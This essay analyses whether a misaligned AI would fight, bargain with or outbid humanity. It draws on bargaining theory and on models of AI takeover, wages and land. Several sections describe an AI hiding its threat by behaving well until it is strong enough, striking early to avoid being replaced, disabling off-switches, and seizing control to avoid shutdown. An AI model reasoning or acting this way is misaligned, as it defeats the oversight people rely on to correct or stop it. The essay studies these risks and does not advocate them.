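Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI which had taken control would have no reason to hurry and could take centuries to kill everyone. Governments with firm control of a population have killed much of it with simple tools. This is a good reply to the idea that extinction is too difficult for a superintelligence, because RAND's 800,000 survivors are safe only if they can hide, recover or fight back, and people under permanent control could do none of these. But the reply assumes that humans have already lost control, so it doesn't refute RAND's conclusion about an AI that tries to kill everyone while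 humans can still resist.

### Which outcomes stay open, and for how long

Each grade of winning requires a different amount of strength. To keep control of resources, humans have to be able to defeat the AI or switch it off. To keep what they had before, they only need to ensure that the AI would lose more by taking it than it would gain. To survive, some humans have to stay out of reach or not be worth pursuing. The table below gives a rough judgement of what humans could hold by force alone, with the AI's strength (a·x) measured as a multiple of human strength (y).

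| AI's strength relative to humans' | What humans could probably hold by force |
|---|---|
| One tenth | Control of resources |
| About equal | Possibly control, after a very costly fight |
| Ten times | Not control, but perhaps some of what they had before, and survival for many |
| Thousands of times | Nothing the AI is determined to take |

Cohen's prediction that nobody should expect to beat a superintelligence is about right for the bottom row. Nothing in the evidence from chess, Go or war suggests that people could hold out against an opponent with both far greater skill and far more resources. Whether they survived would then depend on what the AI wanted and whether it preferred a deal to a fight.

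But an AI would start in the bottom row only if it were already enormously effective. Suppose an AI with a = 100 starts with a thousandth of humanity's resources and doubles its resources every year, while humanity's stay the same.

| Year | Humans' lead in resources | AI's chance if r = 1 | AI's chance if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 250 to 1 | 29% | 6% |
| 3 | 125 to 1 | 44% | 34% |
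| 4 | 63 to 1 | 62% | 80% |
| 6 | 16 to 1 | 86% | 99.6% |

If an advantage is very decisive, humans' chance of winning falls quickly. With r = 3, it would drop from 94 percent in year 2 to 20 percent in year 4, even though humans would still have 63 times the AI's resources in year 4. An AI that could work this out would have good reason to behave well until at least year 4. People would then see the least evidence of a threat in the years when it was easiest to deal with.

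The essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* treats humanity as having lost on the day somebody builds an agent that matches people at strategy, unless the agent's goals are compatible with ours or people enforce limits on what it can do. Taken literally, this is too pessimistic, since an agent with human abilities and a thousandth of the resources would almost certainly lose a fight. It makes more sense as a claim about the long run, because if nobody ever limits the agent's growth, its early weakness only delays humanity's defeat.

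Waiting has risks for the AI as well. Its developers might find the flaw in its goals, or replace it with a newer model that wants something else. An AI that expected to be replaced within a year might act early, even at odds of one in eleven or worse, because it would never get better odds. It would probably fail, and the attempt would warn people while they still had most of the resources.

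## When a stronger agent would rather deal than take

An AI that could beat humanity in a war would still lose something by fighting one. Wars destroy power stations, factories and computers, and fighting uses up resources that both sides could have used for something else. If both can foresee roughly how a war would end, they could divide resources in about the same way without fighting, and share whatever the war would have destroyed. So an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them might still choose not to attack, because it would lose less by making a deal.

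### What fighting wastes

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) models this reasoning for disputes between states. Two sides, A and B, disagree about how to divide a total worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p. Whoever wins, the war leaves A worse off by c_A and B by c_B. War is therefore worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. These two values are the *disagreement point*, which is what each side gets if they reach no agreement. A prefers peace if its share is more than p − c_A, and B prefers peace if A's share is less than p + c_B, so both sides prefer peace if A's share is between these two limits.

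Suppose an AI has a 70% chance of winning a war in which the winner takes all the contested resources, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of those resources by fighting. On average, war would leave the AI with 60% and humans with 20%, so both do better with any deal that gives the AI between 60% and 80%. If the AI takes 70%, for instance, each side gets 10 percentage points more than it could expect from war.

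This result holds even without goodwill or equal strength, but it assumes that the two sides can divide the total as finely as they like and that neither prefers a gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average value. An agent that dislikes risk, like the logarithmic one described earlier, will settle for even less, which makes a deal easier to find.

Wars still happen, and Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders might fight when a better deal exists. They may know things about their own strength that the other side doesn't, and have reason to lie about them. Or they may face a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would prefer some deal to war, but at least one would later gain by breaking it.

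### A promise the AI can't make

An AI that is getting stronger has a commitment problem. Suppose the two sides divide the total afresh every year, the costs of a war last forever, and both sides have a discount factor of 0.99. Receiving the whole total every year is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 today. A war this year would give humans an average of 0.2 a year, which is worth 20. But next year the AI's chance of winning will rise to 95% and stay there. From then on it could get 0.85 a year by fighting, so it will never accept less, and humans can never get more than 0.15. Even if the AI let them have everything this year, peace would be worth at most

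1 + 0.99 × 0.15 / (1 − 0.99) = 15.85

That is less than 20, so humans have reason to strike now, even though they will probably lose. The strike might simply be an attempt to switch the AI off while they still can.

Both sides could do better than war, which would leave the AI with 60 and humans with 20. Splitting the total 70–30 every year would give the AI 70 and humans 30. The AI would happily promise this today, but both sides can foresee that in a year it could get 85 by fighting instead of 70 from the deal.

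As Fearon points out, a declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later. Humans in this position would be fighting for that reason, not because they expected an attack. Fearon's own version is even less favourable to peace, because the losses from war occur only once and the rising side takes everything saved by making a later deal instead of fighting. With the same numbers, war now is worth 29.9 to humans and peace at most 5.9.

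The size of the jump that would make humans strike depends on who gets the better of later deals. If humans could always claim everything the two sides saved by not fighting, they would have reason to strike only if the AI's chance of winning was about to jump above 91%. If the AI claimed it all, a jump to 71% would be enough. If the AI's chance instead rose gradually to 95%, in equal steps over 35 years, the AI could keep the peace by giving humans enough each year to make up for the next step. It would have to give them about 90% of the total at first, but that would still be better for it than war. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds a similar commitment problem in a partnership between humans and an AI whose power grows.

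A rising power can also keep the peace by giving up some of its new strength. For example, an AI might let people keep control of its electricity supply. But conceding a source of power makes a side easier to coerce later. In 1939, Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it feared Stalin would use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war.

Attacking first can be an advantage. Suppose the AI would win 80% of the time if it attacked first and 55% of the time if humans did, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, as before. The AI would attack unless it got a share of at least 0.7, and humans would attack if it got more than 0.65, so no peaceful split is stable. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars, since the European powers of 1914 had already lived at peace with the weapons that supposedly made attack so attractive. But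 the advantage could be more extreme between humans and an AI than between any two armies, because people might be able to switch the AI off in a moment and the AI might be able to disable the switch just as fast.

### Three reasons to expect a war

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to AIs whose collective power is roughly equal to humanity's, and thinks there is a significant chance of war. He considers power shifts one of three especially likely causes of such a war. AIs improve as developers give them more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and may come to improve themselves. Sudden gains are the most dangerous because, unlike gradual ones, they leave little time to adjust the deal.

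Goldstein adds that some of the most obvious deals between humans and AIs would shift power. Letting an AI improve itself a little would make it a little stronger, while agreeing to an off-switch would make it much weaker. An off-switch is also hard to divide, since people either have a working one or they don't. Fearon accepts that indivisible stakes could cause a war in principle, but notes that the two sides could often take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that such disputes are commitment problems. Humans and an AI could toss a coin over the off-switch, but only if each trusted the other to accept losing.

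Disagreement about who would win can also prevent a deal. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 90% chance of winning and people think it has a 50% chance. If war would cost each side 10% of what is at stake, the AI wants at least 80% and people will give it at most 60%. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because we can't infer much from an AI's test scores about how it would do in a war, nobody has fought such a war before, and people can't see how an AI arrives at its plans. Many people may also refuse to believe that an AI could be an opponent, and so take their own victory for granted.

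The two sides can't simply tell each other how strong they are, because each has a reason to exaggerate and so neither should believe the other. Fearon proves that, in a simple version of the game, announcements that a side loses nothing by making don't change the risk of war. Hard evidence would be more convincing, but revealing it can destroy the advantage. Before attacking Russia in 1904, Japan had good reason to think that its army was better than the Russians believed, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. Similarly, an AI that proved it could shut down a power grid by showing how would reveal the vulnerability people needed to fix.

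This cause should fade as the gap in ability grows. A superintelligence could probably estimate its chances of winning well, and people would have less reason to dispute them once its superiority was obvious. Power shifts are more worrying because a larger final gap makes them worse.

Goldstein's remaining cause is about how wars escalate. In the paper's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side limits itself, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, holding back makes sense only if the other side is at least 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies often limit their wars with the help of *focal points*, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for obvious lines that both sides recognise, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. An AI may have no civilians or cities that people could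 spare in return for it sparing theirs, and its data centres may be inside human cities. A war could therefore kill people who would otherwise have lost only their control of resources.

Some of Goldstein's remedies follow directly from these causes: better tests of what AIs can do, limits on how fast they improve, and AIs that reason more like people. A stranger suggestion is to give AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that both sides have a border to respect.

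### How much people could bargain for

These causes explain why humans and an AI might fail to reach a deal that both would prefer. How good the deal would be for humans depends on the disagreement point, which is what each side would get without a deal. Shulman (2010) argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that an AI in a weak position is less likely to succeed if it attacks, and so has less reason to try. Its choice depends on how the value of cooperating compares with the values of winning and losing.

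Write W for what the AI gets if it attacks and wins, L for what it gets if it loses, and D for what it gets from a deal. It attacks only if

p > (D − L) / (W − L)

If winning is worth 100 to the AI, losing is worth 0 and a deal is worth 20, the AI attacks when its chance of winning is above 20%. If people can make the deal worth 60, it attacks only when its chance is above 60%. Shulman suggests two ways to raise this threshold. Developers could build AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy, so that a deal gives them nearly everything they value. People could also make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gains by cooperating and what it gains by winning.

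This protection disappears as the stronger side becomes certain to win. Goldstein writes that the bargaining model "has no application to humans who step on ant-hills", because the stronger side loses less by fighting as its advantage grows. Goldstein's paper therefore does not cover AIs much more powerful than humanity, which are the ones Cohen had in mind.

We can still use the model to see what happens before that point. The AI never accepts less than p − c_A, so humans can get at most the rest, (1 − p) + c_A.

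| AI's chance of winning | What war costs the AI | Most that humans could get |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1 | 40% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 15% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 2% |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 0.02% |

Once the AI is certain to win, humans can bargain for no more than the AI would lose by removing them, and they would get that much only if they negotiated very well. If the dispute is over the surface of the Earth, the 0.02 percent in the bottom row is about the area of Iceland, while cropland, not counting pasture, covers about 3 percent. So even if we were sure that a superintelligence would rather negotiate than fight, we could not conclude that people would keep enough land to feed themselves.

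The losses from war in the model are also relative to what is at stake. A war that wrecked half the world's data centres would be a disaster for an AI that wanted to run a city, but it would hardly matter to one that hoped to use the energy of a billion galaxies, unless it caused a long delay or gave a rival time to appear.

People might improve their position by ensuring that the AI would lose more if it removed them. If they could credibly threaten to destroy 5 percent of what the AI wanted, for example by rigging their power stations with explosives, the most they could bargain for would rise by 5 percent of the total. But the AI would offer nothing extra if it was confident of disabling the explosives first, and not much if it doubted that people would really blow up their own power stations.

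### When robbery doesn't pay

A weaker party has *leverage* if a stronger one would lose by mistreating it. People can have leverage without being able to do any damage, for example by producing something the stronger party wants. The economist Henry Thompson uses this idea in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* to argue that even an AI that doesn't care about people would usually stop short of taking everything. In Thompson's model, the AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Thompson then makes people's position in the model steadily worse.

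| Situation | What might restrain the AI | What it does if this works |
|---|---|---|
| People can punish the AI | Fines, or limits on its electricity and computing power | Buys the zinc |
| It is too strong to punish but has rivals | People can move to a rival's area | Takes a little each period |
| It has no rivals | Robbed people would produce less in future | Taxes people |
| It has only one chance to take anything | People produce only enough to live on | Pays for zinc in advance |

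The threat of punishment deters theft only if people would carry it out. If they lose 3 from a theft and would lose another 5 by punishing it, they are better off letting it go, and the AI steals. It could then take a great deal through a long series of small thefts. People might do better to punish the first theft at a loss, to build a reputation for always retaliating. Fearon notes that small nations sometimes fight losing wars for this reason.

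Leaving for a rival AI helps people only if it would take less and they can bring their means of production. They can move tools and skills, but not a zinc mine or a wheat field. The AIs could also agree not to compete, leaving people with nowhere better to go.

An AI without rivals still has a reason for restraint, because it is effectively the owner of everything people will ever produce. Suppose it gets S by taking everything now, and then only s in each later period, because people who have lost everything have little reason to work. If it taxes people instead, it gets T every period, where S > T > s. With a discount factor of δ, it prefers to tax if

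T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), which rearranges to

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

With S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1, the AI taxes if its discount factor is at least 6/9, or about 0.67. At 0.9, taxing is worth 40 and stealing is worth 19. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to tax, because it could last indefinitely. The worst outcome would then require that people can't punish the AI, that they can't leave, and that it cares little about the future.

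Being taxed could still be grim. Suppose people would produce 16 units a period if left alone, and each percentage point of tax cuts that by 0.16 units. The AI collects the most by taking half of what they produce. People then produce 8 units and keep 4, a quarter of what they would have had without the tax. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning covers slavery. An owner that expected to be around for a long time would feed and educate its slaves and treat their illnesses if that was profitable, and would have no reason for cruelty that gained it nothing.

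The whole argument depends on T being greater than s, meaning that the AI earns more by taxing people than it would earn after robbing them. That is reasonable if all it can do with a stolen mine is wait for the former owners to dig again. But a superintelligence might work the mine with machines. If it can earn 5 a period that way, s is 5, and the condition becomes δ ≥ 6/5, which no discount factor can meet. At a discount factor of 0.99, taxing is worth 400 and stealing is worth 505. Patience doesn't protect people here, because a more patient AI cares more about the extra unit it would earn in every future period by stealing.

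Thompson argues from comparative advantage that even an AI that was better than people at mining zinc might leave the mining to them, because it had better uses for its computing power, such as designing nanomachines. This is a reason to think that human work would be worth something to the AI. But to keep T above s, that work would have to be worth more than anything else the AI could do with the mine, and with the land and energy that keep the miners alive.

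The last row of the table has a similar difficulty. An AI with one chance to take something will take whatever it finds, so people produce only enough to live on. The AI can then pay them in advance to produce more, or ignore them. If the zinc is worth 6 to it and ignoring people is worth 5, it will pay them as long as its discount factor for the wait is at least 5/6. Thompson borrowed this idea from research on how people in west central Africa dealt with bandits before colonial rule. It works because nobody can steal goods that don't exist yet. But land, sunlight and ore already exist, and refusing to work gives people no leverage over an AI that wants the valley they live in empty.

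### Patience before and after a takeover

Thompson warns that developers who build short-sighted AIs may make things worse, because an AI that cares only about the near term has no reason to leave anything for later. This seems to conflict with Cohen's view that short-sighted agents are the safe ones, but the two views concern AIs that already have different amounts of power.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that people might still switch off. It earns 1 unit per step while it runs, and if it stays obedient there is a probability q of shutdown at each step. Obedience is then worth 1/(1 − δ(1 − q)). Seizing control takes one step, costs C and removes the danger for good, so it is worth δ/(1 − δ) − C. With a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, the two compare as follows:

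| Discount factor | Value of obeying | Value of seizing control | AI seizes control if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9 − C | Never, even at no cost |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 99 − C | C is below 48.7 |

Patience makes this AI more dangerous, because a patient AI puts more weight on the future it could lose. In the model, a takeover always succeeds, which makes the temptation look stronger than it would be for an AI that might fail. Saklakov also proves that if the AI would lose nothing by seizing control, no stable peace is possible, because people who understood its incentives would try to shut it down first.

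Saklakov's and Thompson's results are compatible. Together they suggest that a patient AI would first take control to make itself safe and then, if it still had a use for human work, tax people instead of robbing them. Humans would lose control of resources and much of what they had before, but they would survive. A short-sighted AI would be less likely to take control, but more likely to strip people of everything if somebody gave it control.

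### An AI that doesn't trust its own helpers

An AI might also hold back from seeking power because it fears the AIs it would have to create. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) imagines a "jungle" economy in which the stronger party can take everything from the weaker without losing anything. An AI that wants paperclips starts there with no strength. Gans assumes it can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, so to gain power it must create one that specialises in gaining power.

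Such a helper would soon be stronger than the AI that made it. It would want resources for its own purposes, and in the jungle it would take them. The paperclip AI foresees that this would leave it making no paperclips, so it never switches the helper on. It can safely create helpers that do research, because they gain no power over it and have the same reason not to create anything that would gain such power. The AI therefore gets its resources by trading, and people are no worse off for having built it.

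Gans considers two objections. The first is that the AI might program its helper to hand everything over. Gans replies that the helper could never be sure its job was finished, so it would go on gathering power just in case, much as Cohen's agent does to protect its camera. The second is that an AI might improve itself directly while keeping its original goal. Gans admits that the paper can't rule this out and that, if it is possible, the danger returns.

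The argument also works only if the AI is almost certain that its helper would betray it. Suppose the AI can make 10 paperclips alone, 1,000 with a loyal helper and none with a disloyal one. It should switch the helper on if it thinks the chance of loyalty is better than 1%. People face a similar choice with AI. They don't know how to guarantee the loyalty of a superintelligence, yet companies are trying to build one, partly because the rewards would be large. A superintelligence might judge the risk better than we do, but it might also be better at making loyal helpers, and copies of itself would be an obvious first choice.

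### Property rights for AIs

If trade gives an AI a reason to keep the peace, people could try to make trade easier. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, an idea that Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib developed in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). Without such rights, an AI can't sue a customer who refuses to pay, and people can take whatever it earns, so it has less to lose from a war.

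Even a small amount of trade could remove humans' reason to strike first. In the earlier example, where the AI's chance of winning jumps to 95%, peace is worth at most 15.85 to humans and war is worth 20. Suppose trade would add a fraction g to the total every year, and war would end that trade. Peace would then be worth at most 15.85 + 100g to humans, which is more than 20 once g is above about 0.042, or just over 4 percent of the total. This assumes that humans get all the gains from trade. If the AI kept them all, humans would have as much reason to strike as before.

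*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving an AI permanent ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computers it needs to exist. An AI whose existence was secure would find a violent takeover inefficient. This answers Saklakov's problem directly, because an AI that nobody can shut down doesn't need to seize control to stay on. But people would give up the off-switch, the kind of deal that Goldstein warns would itself shift power.

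It is also unclear who would enforce these rights once the AI became too powerful for the courts to control. *Against Coercion* itself asks why an AI would remain loyal after receiving them. An AI about as powerful as a human would have good reasons to value the law, since it would need protection from people and other AIs. A superintelligence with no serious rivals could protect its own property, and would respect ours only as long as it benefited.

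## How humans could be outbid without a fight

An AI that obeyed every law could still acquire the resources people live on by paying more for them than people can afford. It would not need the theft or taxation in Thompson's model. When a farmer's lease ran out, for example, the landowner could rent the land to a data centre that paid more. Whether people then went hungry would depend on what they could earn once machines did every job better, and on what they owned.

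### What comparative advantage promises

Optimists usually cite *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries.

| | Time to make 10 hotdogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
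| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, this takes Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, both get what they want, and the work takes Freedonia 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Freedonia gives up 2.25 buns for every hotdog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5, so trading 2 buns for each hotdog benefits both.

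This shows that Sylvania does better with trade than without it, but not that Sylvanians earn enough to live. If they need all 30 hotdogs and buns to survive and can work only 40 hours, they go hungry with or without trade. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that the principle implies some human work will keep some value, but implies nothing about wages or the number of jobs.

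The example also assumes that the Sylvanians keep their kitchens. In 45 hours they make 45 hotdogs, but Freedonians could make 75 in the same time. If kitchens are scarce and Freedonia has workers to spare, it can pay more rent for Sylvania's kitchens than the Sylvanians can. Yudkowsky makes the same point about European settlers in America, who could gain more from Native Americans' land than from trading with them.

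### Smith's case for well-paid work

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people might keep well-paid jobs even though AI may become better than them at every task. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on deals. AI faces a similar trade-off, since only so much computing power is available at any time.

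The full essay, which Smith reposted in his newsletter Noahpinion in 2026, gives an example. Suppose some amount of computing can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. If the same computing could do $2,000 of electrical engineering, using it for the appointment wastes $1,000. The AI should do the engineering and leave the patient to the human doctor, even though it is five times as good at medicine. Smith adds that cheaper computing wouldn't change this, because a richer society would find ever more valuable things for AI to do.

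The comparative advantage argument needs a limit that applies to AI and not to people. Computing power is such a limit because human brains don't run on chips, but both people and AI need energy. Smith concedes that if more energy is all it takes to get more computing, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings" to run more AI. A comment on *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* argues that if an AI worker needs fewer physical resources to run than a person needs to stay alive, comparative advantage protects people only in theory.

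Smith replies that governments would probably step in before people starved, and that chips are hard to make for reasons that have little to do with energy. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have not changed much over the long run. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* also argues that computing will stay scarce, partly because it needs land, capital and electricity. But people need land and electricity too, so if these keep computing scarce, we are in the case Smith concedes. In the preface to the 2026 repost, Smith puts more weight on this danger and recommends laws to stop data centres from using too much of the land and energy that people need.

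*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* (Am I Stronger Yet?) makes the broader objection that Smith's model relies on simplifying assumptions that fail once AI is strong enough. The most important one here is that people and machines don't compete for the same inputs.

### A hectare of wheat or a hectare of computers

A hectare of wheat yields about 4 tonnes, enough to feed 15 people for a year after allowing for seed and waste. The same hectare covered in solar panels might supply an average of 100 kilowatts. So the land that feeds one person could supply 6.7 kilowatts, while that person's body uses only a tenth of a kilowatt.

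Suppose an AI can do one person's work with computers that draw 1 kilowatt, and that the chips, buildings and solar panels for it cost $5,000 a year. A hectare of solar panels can then power 100 AI workers. If a year of this work is worth V dollars, and the owners of computers have run out of cheaper land, they will bid the yearly rent up to 100 × (V − 5,000) dollars a hectare. Employers won't pay a person more than V dollars a year for the same work. If a hectare of wheat feeds 15 people and costs $600 a year to grow before rent, a year's food for one person costs (600 + rent)/15 dollars.

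| Most a person can earn in a year | Rent per hectare | A year's food for one person |
|---|---|---|
| $5,003 | $300 | $60 |
| $5,500 | $50,000 | $3,373 |
| $5,875 | $87,500 | $5,873 |
| $6,000 | $100,000 | $6,707 |
| $10,000 | $500,000 | $33,373 |

Once pay rises above about $5,875 a year, it no longer covers food. Someone who goes from $5,500 to $6,000 gets a 9 percent raise but can no longer afford to eat. As the work becomes more valuable, so does the land that could power a machine to do it, which makes food more expensive to grow there. If the chips and other equipment cost only $1,000 a year, the threshold would be a wage of about $1,170.

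The result depends on a hectare powering 100 AI workers but feeding only 15 people. If each AI worker drew more than 6.7 kilowatts, a hectare would power fewer than 15 of them, and a person's wage would cover food however high rents went. Factories that turned electricity into food at 20 percent efficiency could also help people, because feeding a person would then take only half a kilowatt, less than an AI worker uses.

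The argument that humans could be outbid also depends on land being scarce, but land for computing is not scarce. At 100 kilowatts a hectare, solar panels for AI's present 30 gigawatts would cover 300,000 hectares, an area equal to about 0.02 percent of the world's cropland. AI's power use would have to double about 12 times before the panels covered as much land as all cropland, and companies would presumably use deserts first.

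### Prices in 2026

Data centres are already raising some prices. PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. For the year that began in June 2026, it pays about $329 a day for each megawatt, up from $29 two years earlier, and a cap kept the price from going higher. PJM's independent market monitor attributes much of the increase to data centres, though power station closures and new auction rules also contributed. These payments are only one part of an electricity bill, so bills have risen by a much smaller percentage.

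Memory chips have become more expensive. In early 2026 the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by more than half in one quarter, as manufacturers gave priority to AI servers. People buying phones and laptops need the same chips. Data centres compete for land mostly near power lines and fibre-optic cables, and they occupy far too little farmland to noticeably affect food prices.

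The bidders in all these markets are companies that people own and run, and most of what they sell goes to other people. So the prices show how a rich buyer can make a necessity more expensive for everyone else, but not how an AI buying for its own purposes would behave. Outbidding can be deadly even when every bidder is human. Smith mentions a famine in late nineteenth-century India that killed millions and was probably made worse by farmers switching to cash crops for distant buyers.

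### Where two models put wages

The hectare example has one kind of work and fixed costs. Economists have built fuller models of what happens to wages when machines can do everything, and their results depend heavily on what they assume is scarce.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into small tasks, with machines first taking over those that need the least computing. As long as enough tasks remain that only people can do, labour is scarce and automation can raise wages. With K units of capital and L units of labour, this scarcity ends when machines can do a share K/(K + L) of the tasks. In an example with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, that share is 91 percent. Wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then soon fall by about 85 percent. From then on, a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital.

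Korinek and Suh also simulate an economy in which machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise a little, then collapse before the 20 years are up, while output growth eventually reaches 18 percent a year. If there are always enough tasks left for people, wages can rise forever. A society could arrange this by reserving some jobs for humans, such as judge and priest.

The outlook is worse when the model includes something that nobody can make more of, such as land, minerals or sunlight. Once labour is no longer scarce, output is

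Y = A(K + L)^α M^(1−α)

where A is the level of technology, M is the amount of the fixed resource, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The wage is αA(M/(K + L))^(1−α), which falls as capital accumulates, because each worker and machine has less of M to work with. It stops falling when the return on capital is too low for anyone to build more. With the paper's parameter values, wages start at about 1.4 units of output and fall to 0.5 after full automation if nothing is in fixed supply. With a fixed resource, they end up at 0.14. In this version, even having an endless supply of tasks that only people can do doesn't save wages. If the fixed resource earns 10 percent of income and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, wages peak after about ten years.

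In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computing power is scarce at any given time but grows without limit. Machines eventually take part in all the work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy. In the simplest case, output is then A(Q + H), where Q is the amount of computing power, H is the amount needed to replace everyone's work, and A is what a unit of computing produces. Each worker earns the value of the computing that could replace them. If H is 10 and Q grows from 10 to 990, workers' share of income falls from 50 percent to 1 percent, but their wages don't change.

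Specialization doesn't protect workers, because the automated part of the economy keeps growing. If only people produced energy, for example, there would soon be too little for everything else, so machines have to produce it too. People may keep some less essential jobs, perhaps in crafts or hospitality, but these pay less than it would cost to automate them.

Restrepo's model also casts doubt on Smith's claim that AI's time will become ever more valuable. When a shortage of computing limits automation, the value of each unit falls as the supply grows, until it levels off at A. But if AI does scientific research too, better technology raises the value of computing and of the human work that saves it. Korinek and Suh likewise find that automating research raises wages. So pay could rise as Smith claims, mainly because of new technology.

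Restrepo proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and go on producing as they used to. But Restrepo notes that the proof fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited, because AI would help expand the supply of both and because wages and rents together would still rise. That total includes landowners' rent, so it could rise while people without land became poorer.

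| Model | What is scarce | Where a worker's pay ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | Computing power | High, and possibly rising |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | Capital, which people can keep adding to | The return on a unit of capital |
| Korinek and Suh, with a fixed resource | Land, minerals or sunlight | The lowest return at which anyone maintains capital |
| Restrepo | Computing power | At most the cost of the computing that could replace the worker |
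| Restrepo, with other finite resources | Computing power, land and energy | Possibly less than before AI, though wages and rents together rise |

None of these models predicts a wage of zero, but they measure pay in units of general output, so they can't show whether wages would buy enough food once land is the most sought-after thing in the economy. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* draws on both papers to argue that AI could stop depending on people.

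### What happened to the horses

Horses are the standard example of workers whose labour stopped paying for their keep. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*) and fell to fewer than 3.4 million by 1958 (Csorba, 1959, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*). The number of farm tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954 (Southeast AgNet, 2026). Motor vehicles replaced horses even faster off farms, where the number of horses fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

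A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. American horses and mules used about 93 million acres in 1915 and 5 million by 1960. Farmers used most of the freed land to grow food and fibre for people.

But Smith points out that calories were getting cheaper when the horses disappeared, while city land for stables and the human time needed to look after horses were not. Rising food prices therefore don't explain the disappearance. A worker can become too expensive to keep even while food prices are falling, if the value of the work falls faster.

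The decline was slow, and much of it probably happened because owners bred fewer replacements. In 1940, plants that made animal food slaughtered only 6 percent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms. By 1956 the figure was 49 percent, and most of the meat went to dogs and cats. About two-thirds of the farms that still worked their horses or mules in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days that year.

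The comparison with people fails in an important respect because horses owned nothing. They couldn't buy tractors, vote to tax them, or decide how many foals to have. If they had owned the 93 million acres that fed them, they could have rented the land to farmers with tractors and lived on the income. Horses also did better once people had reasons to keep them other than work. By 1999 the United States had about 5.3 million horses and similar animals, presumably in large part because people enjoy riding.

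### Living on rent

People who own enough land don't need wages. In the hectare example, the rent that makes food unaffordable goes to the hectare's owner. Anyone who owns a fifteenth of a hectare can afford food at any rent, because their rental income rises as fast as the rent included in the price of their food. The world's 1.5 billion hectares of cropland would give each of 8 billion people nearly three times that much.

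The economist Robin Hanson proposed a future of this kind in his 2009 Overcoming Bias post *Prefer Law to Values*. He compares people living among far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so above all they need the locals to respect their property. If the robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, Hanson expects people's "retirement income" to buy them a comfortable place in a very rich world. On this view, the robots' values matter much less than their respect for the law.

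Many people would have almost nothing to retire on. The World Inequality Lab estimates that the poorest half of humanity owns about 2 percent of the world's wealth. If they owned cropland in the same proportion, each would have about a ninth of the land they needed to feed themselves. The real share may be higher because many poor people are farmers, but few city dwellers own any cropland.

AIs could later outbid even people who start out rich. Suppose people and AIs each own half of all wealth and earn 10 percent a year on it. The AIs reinvest everything, but people spend some of their income, so people's wealth grows by only 7 percent a year. After 50 years, people are 29 times as rich as they were, but they own only 20 percent of total wealth, which has grown 73-fold. If land prices have kept pace with total wealth, people can buy only 40 percent as much land as they could at the start.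 They would be safer holding land than shares or money, if they never had to sell it.

Hanson's plan also requires the law to keep protecting people. He seems to hope that robots would not undermine a law they also depend on. But a law can protect some owners and not others. The United States took land from Native Americans while keeping its settlers' titles secure. Robots could do the same if they could agree on a rule that excluded humans without putting their own property in doubt.

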